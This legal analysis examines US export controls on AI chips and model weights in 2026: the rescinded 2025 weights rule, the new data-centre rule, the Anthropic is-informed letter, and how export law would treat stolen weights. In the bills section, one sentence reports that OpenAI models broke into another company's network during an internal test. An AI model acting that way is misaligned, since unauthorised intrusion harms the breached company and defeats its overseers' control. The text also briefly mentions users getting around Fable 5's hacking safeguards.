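The licence requirement of November 2023 covered chips for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever those companies operated. For the most powerful chips, the 2025 rule moved this requirement into the section that contained its new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, some chip exporters wondered whether the old one still applied.

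BIS answered a year later with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, which confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, a law-firm alert, warned that industry confusion might have led to inadvertent violations and noted that BIS had pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad in the meantime. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

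The clarification had no effect on weights. BIS could still apply an older licence requirement to chips, but 4E091 was the first requirement written for weights, so non-enforcement suspended the whole control on them. Less than two weeks after the clarification, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by private letter, although 4E091 was still on the Commerce Control List.

### What the November 2026 rule removed

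The formal rescission came at the end of a rule about something else. BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" in the middle of a political storm over chips reaching China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export regulation. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for AI.)

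BIS states in the rule that it is rescinding the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the 2025 rule's other changes. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h) and a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies move chips between countries while making them.

Gayed lists each deletion. He writes for investors, but his list agrees with the law firm's account and is detailed enough to trace through the regulations.

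| Provision of the 2025 rule | What it did | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Classified closed weights above the compute threshold | Deleted |
| § 734.9(l) | Claimed weights trained abroad on listed chips | Deleted |
| § 742.6(a)(13) | Required a licence for weights to every destination | Requirement deleted |
| License Exception AIA | Let companies from listed countries receive weights without a licence | Deleted |
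| Red Flag 28 | Warned cloud providers about training models for foreign customers | Deleted |
| Supplement No. 10 to part 748 | Set security conditions for AIA sites and validated data centres | No longer binds anyone |
| § 734.9(h), worldwide scope | Makes most advanced chips subject to the EAR everywhere | Kept |

Gayed does not list Supplement No. 10 among the deletions. The supplement applied only to hosts that used AIA or held validated data-centre status. He lists both schemes as abolished, so its security conditions have no legal force even if the text survives. A host may still follow them because a customer's contract requires it.

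BIS repealed the 2025 rule itself, and that repeal does not bar it from issuing a similar rule later. If Congress had struck down the rule by joint resolution, BIS would have needed a new statute to issue another in substantially the same form.

### The new duties of data centres

The November 2026 rule replaces the quotas with a control on data centres that serve companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units, or about 760 H100s. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

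Suppose a Chilean operator owns 5,000 Nvidia H200s and rents 700 of them to the local subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The H200 has the same rated performance as the H100, so this comes to about 11.1 million units and needs no licence. If the customer asks for 200 more, the total rises to 14.2 million and the operator must get a licence first. The operator would still need one if it supplied the extra chips from a second site across the border, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains. The control also applies to servers built by a foreign manufacturer if they contain the American chips, however small the chips' share of the server's value.

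Operators also have to investigate who their customers are, including any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user, because it did not think they posed the same threat. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs some way of knowing what its customer is running.

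Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means losing its supply of new chips. Many of these contracts were signed when BIS's published opinions held that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past arrangements contestable and suggests that companies raise them in public comments, due by January 19, 2027.

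### Five countries and a warning

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, the first of which is due on December 1, 2026. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly.

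The administration had criticised the 2025 rule for sorting countries into classes, but in these five countries it now distinguishes between owners more sharply than the rule did. AIA was open to companies from 19 destinations, while the new exemption is open only to American ones. A French cloud company that wants to build in São Paulo therefore needs a licence for its chips, but an American competitor there does not.

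BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. It can also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS's summary of the rule gives no test for tolerating evasion, so the United States can act on suspicion, and governments that want to comply have no standard to meet.

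In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, praised the rule that abolished the weights control, but his statement mentions only chips. Before the 2025 rule, his committee had asked BIS to limit both chips and weights.

### What the rule leaves uncovered

The November 2026 rule restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad but not the models they can run on it. An American developer's closed weights are no longer on the Commerce Control List and are classified as EAR99 again. The developer can therefore send them without a licence even to an ordinary private company in Shanghai, unless the recipient or the use is restricted. The leading laboratories have strong commercial reasons not to do this.

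The threshold of 12 million units restricts training much more than it restricts the use of a finished model. A company with 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But 15 H200s can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so a customer just under the threshold could run about 50 copies of it. If a Chinese company obtained an American model's weights, it could rent enough chips in Chile to run the model at scale, and the Chilean operator would not need a licence under the new control.

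## Could Commerce control a model again without the 2025 rule?

The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model's weights within hours by sending the developer an is-informed letter. It sent one about two Anthropic models in June 2026, and it kept the power to do so after 4E091 was deleted five months later. Unlike the 2025 rule, the June letter also restricted customers who only wanted to use the models. Commerce withdrew the letter before any court could decide whether that restriction was lawful.

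### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law-firm article, notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards and Anthropic offered it to far fewer customers.

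Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, it required Anthropic to get an individual licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. That included foreign employees in Anthropic's offices, unless they were permanent residents. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

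The government believed that users could get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that Commerce would halt almost all new releases if it applied the same standard to the whole industry.

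The administration thought the problem was much more serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the problem, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Export controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

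On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. It had thus gained some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet released, without issuing a regulation.

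### The two powers Commerce cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law-firm analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter.

One was ECRA's power over emerging technologies, in section 4817 of title 50, US Code. The government must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, through a process that involves several departments and public comment. Commerce must then control those technologies, and it may use interim controls, such as telling a particular person that it needs a licence. Congress therefore expected Commerce to use letters of this kind. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). One reason may be that economic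 considerations restrain the power, as Cremean (2026) notes in a law review article on ECRA. The government has to weigh how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States.

The other ground was § 744.22(b) of the EAR. Section 744.22 requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 item, if the exporter knows it is going to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for specific transactions because the risk of diversion to such users is unacceptable.

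Neither ground fits a worldwide letter well. The emerging-technology power has no country limit, but it covers only technologies that the government has identified through a required process, and Commerce announced no such process for these models. The military-intelligence provision does not require that process, but it covers only the listed countries.

### Was the letter lawful?

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce could answer that an intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name, so a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. That is a reasonable argument for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it does not explain why Anthropic needed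 a licence for a Canadian engineer on its own staff, whom it knew and could vet.

The letter also treated the models as "technology", but according to Mayer Brown, Commerce did not say which item the models helped anyone develop, produce or use. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might count as technology if they help users develop controlled items, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the models, not their answers, and that an answer does not exist until someone requests it.

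Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit for export law. But Commerce seems to have controlled more than the weights. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same weights, from June 26 an organisation on the list could use those weights without a licence under one name but not the other. The two versions differed in their safeguards and in who was allowed to use them.

The letter is hardest to defend where it treats access as an export. That contradicts BIS's long-standing position on cloud services, and Mayer Brown reports that the three advisory opinions behind it were still on BIS's website. Commerce could argue that access amounts to a release because customers can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

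Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for published software. That defence looks weak, because Anthropic never released the weights and could close any customer's account.

A letter that covered only weights would avoid the dispute about access, because copying the file to a server abroad is plainly an export. Commerce would still have to show that weights are technology or software, and justify any requirement that went beyond the countries in § 744.22. Justifying a broader requirement would be harder for weights than for a public service, because a developer sends weights to a few data centres that it can identify in advance.

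Some observers also doubted Commerce's motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) asks why Commerce chose Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk earlier that year after a dispute over military uses of its models. OpenAI had a comparable model on the market. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but Commerce did not publicly impose a licence requirement on the company.

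### Kessler's defence and the questions from Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon and said the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, assesses models, and that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

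That describes how BIS normally issues letters under the EAR, but not how Commerce could use the emerging-technology power without first identifying a technology through the process in section 4817. Four House members, two from each party, had raised this point on June 18 in the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a twelve-question letter to Lutnick. They also asked whether models that remained unrestricted, including open ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers.

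Kessler told the committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's review process. Developers can still decline the review, but they then risk a compulsory licence requirement days after launch. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. When Keith Self, a Republican member, questioned BIS's policies, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

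In a letter of August 3, five Democratic senators asked how a company could contest a restriction and what authority officials had to demand changes to a model by threatening export controls (US Senate, 2026). They argued that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. That concern also applies to weights, since a foreign host that builds a service around an American model loses its investment if the developer can no longer send updates.

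### Four routes to a new control

Commerce could control weights again by letter, through a temporary 0Y521 classification, or by adding a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) to the Commerce Control List. Congress could also control them by statute.

| Route | Speed | Publicity | Who must comply | Effect on a foreign host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Hours or days | Private, unless someone discloses it | Only those BIS informs | Restricts deliveries from the developer, but binds the host only if BIS informs it too |
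| 0Y521 classification | Probably weeks or months | Published in the Federal Register | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the item | Host needs a licence to pass the weights on, except to Canada |
| New ECCN | Months, or less if BIS reuses the 2025 text | Published in the Federal Register | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the item | Host must follow the conditions BIS sets for transfers |
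| Statute | Often years | Public | Whoever Congress names | Could also cover remote access |

BIS could send another letter. It has long used letters to act before it has a rule ready. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell its most advanced chips to China, and six weeks later it published the first general controls on such chips. Just Security says these letters often precede public restrictions. They usually concern particular counterparties.

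A letter has limited effect on copies already abroad. Suppose an American developer gives a French hosting company its weights in May, when no licence is required, and BIS sends the developer a letter in June. The developer now needs a licence to send an updated version, but the French company can keep running the old one. It can also pass a copy to a Brazilian customer, because the weights are EAR99 and BIS has not informed the French company of any requirement.

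BIS could send the French company its own letter, since US-origin weights remain subject to the EAR in France. But it would first have to know that the company had a copy. If the company then gave copies to three customers under licence, BIS would have to write to each of them or cover further transfers in the licence conditions.

**The 0Y521 series.** BIS created this series in 2012 for items it wants to control before it has agreed on a permanent entry. Weights would be classified as 0E521 if BIS treated them as technology or 0D521 if it treated them as software. The Defense and State departments have to agree, and either the item must give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or there must be a foreign policy reason to control it.

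The classification normally lasts one year. BIS can extend it for up to two more if the United States has proposed a similar control to its partners in an international export control group, and for longer if the head of BIS finds that the national interest requires it. BIS has already used the series for machine learning. In January 2020 it gave the classification 0D521 to software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and it extended the classification a year later.

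Items in the 0Y521 series generally need a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. Unless BIS wrote looser terms, a French or Japanese host would be worse off than under the 2025 rule, which let it receive weights under License Exception AIA. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 once it has decided which technical parameters make a model dangerous. If BIS published an entry, all developers would at least know where the limit was. The entry would cover American weights wherever they were, but not weights that a French laboratory had trained, unless BIS also brought back a foreign direct product rule for them.

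BIS could put a version of ECCN 4E091 back on the Commerce Control List under its general ECRA power to list and license items, without using section 4817. It could issue the entry as an interim final rule that takes effect on publication, as it did with its chip rule in November 2026. The 2025 rule took at least eight months from the first press reports to publication. A new draft could reuse much of its text, but other departments and the White House would still have to review the draft.

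For foreign hosts, the main advantage over a letter is that BIS could set general conditions and create a licence exception for sites that meet them. BIS can attach conditions to individual licences under any of these routes, but a host would not know those conditions until somebody applied.

By early December 2026 BIS had given no sign of planning such an entry. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but the summary of the chip rule that BIS issued in November lists no new control on weights.

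**Congress could pass a statute** that settles whether weights are technology and whether access is an export, and that sets the criteria and the procedure for appeals. Anthropic, the five senators and Rozenshtein all want a statutory process, but a company that supports one in principle may still oppose its terms.

### The bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act is the bill closest to the dispute over the June letter. It would extend export controls to a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection, according to the congressional summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

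Critics of the letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have power over remote access. The point is fair politically, but courts give little weight to what a later Congress thought an earlier statute meant. The bill would make a future letter about a hosted model much easier to defend, but it would not itself require a licence to send weights abroad.

Other proposals concern the release and operation of dangerous models. Congress has dozens of AI bills before it, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill's sponsors introduced it in July, after OpenAI models broke into another company's network during an internal test. *The FRONTIER Act Explained*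 (Restrepo, 2026) says that another House bill from that month, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A power to block a model's release would not necessarily restrict the export of its weights. A developer could keep a model off the market and still copy the weights to a data centre in Norway for its own research. To control such transfers, Congress would need to add an export provision or leave the matter to BIS.

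### What a court could review

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond what ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions, allow. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it, so no judge ruled on the merits.

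Courts can sometimes continue a case after the government backs down, if the dispute is likely to recur and is of a kind that usually ends before a court can rule. But Legion had its model back, so it had little reason to keep paying lawyers. Anthropic never sued over the letter, and HSF Kramer thinks cooperation may work better than litigation for companies in its position. If other developers agree, Commerce could send several more letters before a court considers one.

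A challenger would also have fewer arguments than usual. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires an agency to take public comments on a new rule and lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence, but ECRA exempts export controls from both provisions. Ordinary review applied in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) examines the administrative record behind the supply chain designation and calls it "slim". A court could not have reviewed Commerce's evidence about Fable 5 in the same way.

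A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statute, but such claims are hard to win. FedEx challenged BIS's penalties for carrying illegal exports on this ground and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2022. The court agreed that it could hear such a claim despite ECRA's exemption, but required a clear violation of the statute. In 2025, the Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* that a challenger must normally show that the agency violated a specific prohibition. A company might therefore lose even if Commerce's reading of "technology" or "export" were awkward.

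Under section 4817, Commerce may not use its emerging-technology power to control anything that IEEPA protects, including "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit on sanctions that the EAR lacks. That is true of most export controls, but not of those that rest on section 4817. A court probably would not put a language model in the same class as a film. A model's written answers fit the term better, so the argument is stronger against a control on access than against one on weights. Commerce could avoid the argument by relying on other parts of ECRA.

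### Are weights speech?

Any control Commerce imposes under ECRA must still comply with the Constitution. The closest precedents are challenges to a 1990s requirement that exporters of encryption software get a government licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, argued that the requirement violated the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion and applicants no adequate access to a court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not strike down the export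 rules.

Weights differ from source code because nobody writes or reads them to communicate. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare contends instead that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because of what they are made of, so the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test to restrict them.

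A control limited to closed weights would probably survive even if courts gave weights some First Amendment protection. A developer that sends a file under contract to a data centre in São Paulo is not addressing the public, and the government's interest is in what the file can do. The developer would have a better case if BIS tried to stop it from publishing the weights. The 2025 rule exempted published models, so it avoided the situation most like Bernstein's.

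Foreign hosts could not bring this claim themselves. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so an American developer or customer would have to sue. A customer like Legion could argue that it has a right to receive the model's answers, but that right would not help a host obtain the model's weights.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing regime. Judging by the encryption cases, these would include clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. BIS could write the criteria and the deadline into a new rule, but only Congress could restore ordinary court review.

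## What could a revived rule demand of a host holding stolen weights?

A host with stolen weights has no contract with the developer and has never asked BIS for permission. The EAR can still forbid the host to use or even keep them, but only if someone violated the EAR in getting them to the host, and only once the host knows of the violation. A new classification would matter mainly because it would make almost any theft across a border such a violation.

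### From the theft to the host

An intruder who breaks into an American developer's network and copies a 2-terabyte model from Virginia to a rented server in Kuala Lumpur has exported the weights under the EAR. The regulations treat any transmission of an item out of the United States as an export, regardless of who owns the item or whether the owner agreed. But the export breaks the EAR only if it needed a licence.

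Four conditions must hold before the EAR stops the Malaysian company that owns the server from keeping or using the copy:

1. The weights are subject to the EAR.
2. Someone exported, reexported or transferred them without a licence that the movement required.
3. The company stores, uses or otherwise deals in that copy.
4. The company knows of the violation.

American closed weights meet the first condition wherever they are. The second depends on how BIS classifies them and where they go.

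| Where the thief sends the weights | EAR99, as now | With a classification like 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cloud company in Malaysia | No violation | Violation |
| A company on the Entity List | Usually a violation | Violation |
| Chinese military intelligence | Violation, if the thief knows who the recipient is | Violation |
| North Korea | Violation | Violation |
| A French company whose site meets AIA's security conditions | No violation | No violation, if the new rule keeps AIA's wording |

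The last row reflects an oversight in the 2025 rule. License Exception AIA did not require the weights' owner to consent to the export, so a rogue employee could have sent a model to a French competitor without breaking the EAR. A new exception should require the owner's consent.

A thief could also take the weights from an authorised site abroad. Under 4E091, sending them on to another country, or to another company in the same country, would have needed a licence too, unless the recipient and its site qualified for AIA.

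A thief might encrypt the weights before sending them and claim the exemption for end-to-end encrypted technology. At most, this would delay the violation, because the thief would still need a licence to decrypt them in Malaysia.

A thief's export of the weights does not by itself make the developer an exporter. But *Part 764*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation on violations and sanctions, forbids anyone to "permit" a violation. BIS might try to use that against a developer that knew of an intrusion and did nothing to stop it.

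### The gap without a classification

If a criminal gang stole a model in December 2026 and sold it to an ordinary company in Malaysia or Brazil, the gang would break several American laws but probably not the EAR. The buyer could run the model and pass it on to other ordinary companies without permission from BIS.

The end-use and end-user controls fill only part of this gap. They apply to people who "knowingly" send an item to a prohibited recipient, and a hacker who sells through a broker may not know who the buyer is. The control on military intelligence covers the intelligence organisations of a country's armed services, so it may not cover China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency that American prosecutors have repeatedly accused of hacking.

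BIS could send the Malaysian company an is-informed letter. The company would then need a licence to transfer the weights, but it could keep running the model. The letter would not make the original theft a violation of the EAR.

A new rule would also apply only to movements of weights after it took effect. If a thief exported weights in March without violating the EAR and the rule took effect in June, the March export would not violate the rule. A host that already had the file could keep it, but anyone who later knowingly received an unlicensed copy from that host would risk penalties.

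An export that violated a requirement remains a violation after the requirement is lifted. When the United States lifted its embargo on Libya in April 2004, goods that people had shipped there illegally remained off limits to anyone who knew their history. BIS had to add a section to Part 764 before people could lawfully use or repair them. For less sensitive goods, people must report what they know about how the item reached Libya, and they must do so within 90 days of first dealing with it. For the rest, they need a licence.

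By the same logic, if a thief sent 4E091 weights to Malaysia without a licence in June 2026, that copy is still tainted even though BIS has since deleted the entry. A copy sent in December would not be tainted, because the entry was gone by then. A new rule could copy the Libyan arrangement to encourage innocent holders to come forward, though BIS would be much less willing to let them keep using the weights.

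### What General Prohibition 10 forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* contains the prohibition that reaches the host. It covers any item subject to the EAR that someone has exported, reexported or transferred, or is going to. A person who knows of a past, imminent or planned violation in connection with the item may not, without BIS authorisation, order, buy, finance, store, use, conceal, remove, sell, loan, transfer, dispose of, export, reexport, transport, forward or "otherwise service" it, in whole or in part. No licence exception overrides the prohibition. ECRA contains almost the same words, so the prohibition has a basis in statute as well as in BIS's own regulation.

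Most export rules cover only the movement of items, but General Prohibition 10 also covers a host that only stores the file. It also covers suppliers who know about the theft. A contractor's maintenance of the servers might count as servicing the item, and a lender's loan might count as financing it.

General Prohibition 10 might also reach the host's customers. Under BIS's long-standing view of cloud services, a bank that sends prompts to a hosted model receives no export. But the bank arguably "uses" the model, and the prohibition applies even if that use is not an export. A court might decide that this reads "uses" too broadly, especially in a criminal case, but the risk could be enough to lead a cautious bank to leave the host.

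The phrase "in connection with the item" causes a different problem, because the EAR was written for things that exist in one place. If the "item" is the model itself, a single theft would extend the prohibition to every copy, and an authorised French host that heard about the theft would have to stop using its own copy. BIS cannot have intended that, so the sensible reading is that the prohibition covers only the stolen copy and anything copied from it. A new rule should state this, since neither General Prohibition 10 nor 4E091 did.

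### When a host "knows"

The EAR's definition of knowledge, which NYU Compliance & Enforcement quotes, includes both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, applies the same idea to companies that pay an agent and deliberately avoid asking what the agent does with the money.

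In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a "reasonable person" standard that would have made it easier to penalise careless companies, but the proposal was not adopted, and the definition of knowledge still requires awareness of a high probability. A revived rule could set a stricter standard for model weights alone. That would press hosts to examine what their customers upload, which many of them cannot do.

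It is also unclear whether BIS may attribute every employee's knowledge to the company. Export Law Blog, discussing a case against the manufacturer Amplifier Research, points out that neither the definition nor § 764.2 settles this. The question matters for cloud companies because the engineer who notices a strange file may never speak to the lawyer who reads BIS's notices.

General Prohibition 10 would also require prosecutors to show that the host knew of a violation of export law, which is not quite the same as knowing that someone stole the file. A Malaysian manager could be sure that a model came from a hacker without knowing that sending it to Malaysia required an American licence. A public notice would address this by telling hosts about both the theft and the licence requirement.

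### Precedents for a public warning

BIS has issued such notices before. In March 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of new US controls. International Trade Insights quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying the purpose was "to put the world on notice". Anyone who then refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft would have had trouble claiming not to know about the apparent violation.

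The closer precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which concerns Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning that using them risked a violation. The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and also covers any chip fast enough to fall under ECCN 3A090 from a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5.

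BIS did not trace any particular chip. It reasoned from how companies make them:

- The designer sends its files to a chip factory, which probably needs a licence.
- The factory sends the finished chips back to the designer or seller, which probably needs another.
- A company on the Entity List may have taken part, which could require a licence too.

BIS concluded that there was "a high probability" that a licence had been necessary, a phrase that also appears in the definition of knowledge. Unless the companies had obtained one, the chips were probably the product of a violation. BIS addressed the warning to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad" and told buyers to confirm with their suppliers that it had authorised both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chip. It promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip solely to test its technical capabilities.

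A notice about stolen weights could follow the same pattern. BIS would name the model, state that sending it abroad required a licence, and tell hosts to ask for proof of authorisation. It could exempt security researchers who examine a suspicious file to identify it.

The inference would be stronger than for chips in one respect. Huawei sells Ascend chips openly, but the developer of a closed model gives copies to very few sites, so a copy anywhere else is very likely stolen. BIS could say so with confidence only if it knew where the lawful copies were, so a new rule would need to require exporters to report their locations. A notice would also reveal the theft, which the developer or an intelligence agency might want to keep secret while investigating.

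### A cloud company and its tenant

The Malaysian company in the first example rents storage and chips to thousands of customers, one of which has uploaded the stolen model. If the company holds 50 petabytes of customer data, the file is 0.004 percent of it. The customer has encrypted the file, and its rental of 15 H200s to run the model looks like any other AI company's.

The company is storing the item without knowing about the violation, so it has not breached General Prohibition 10. The EAR does not require it to search its customers' files, but it should still take notice of what Bureau of Industry and Security guidance calls "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances in a transaction. It would be a red flag if a tenant paid through a shell company and asked the host to switch off the access logs.

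The company could still be liable, because Part 764 separately forbids aiding or causing a violation. BIS holds that civil liability for this requires no proof of knowledge. That reading survived a court challenge by FedEx, which had carried parcels without knowing that they were illegal exports. A cloud company whose network carries stolen weights out of the United States is in a similar position to FedEx. One that only stores them afterwards has a better defence, since the export was already complete.

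If BIS then sends a general notice saying only that a certain model has been stolen, the company still has no particular reason to suspect this tenant. A notice naming the tenant's account would probably make the company aware of a high probability that the tenant holds stolen weights. According to the law firm blog GW Thompson Law, an outside tip-off may not always be enough to prove knowledge, since the recipient may never have read it. BIS can meet that objection by getting a written acknowledgement. A company that deliberately leaves BIS's letters unopened is avoiding facts, which the definition of knowledge covers.

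The company cannot read the encrypted file, but it can ask the tenant for proof that BIS authorised the transfer, as buyers of Chinese chips are supposed to do. If the tenant has no convincing answer, the company should stop running the model and block copies from leaving. From then on, even keeping the file violates General Prohibition 10. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* says that BIS's policy statement on AI training, issued the same day as the chip guidance, may allow BIS to impute knowledge to cloud providers because it puts them on notice.

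All this assumes that the weights needed a licence. If they were EAR99 and went to an ordinary company, the host would learn from the notice about a theft but not about a violation of the EAR, and could ignore the notice without violating General Prohibition 10.

### A fine-tuned copy

A start-up in Jakarta buys an unnamed model from a broker for $200,000 and fine-tunes it to answer questions about Indonesian law. The fine-tuned model remains under US jurisdiction because BIS can treat it as the same American item in altered form.

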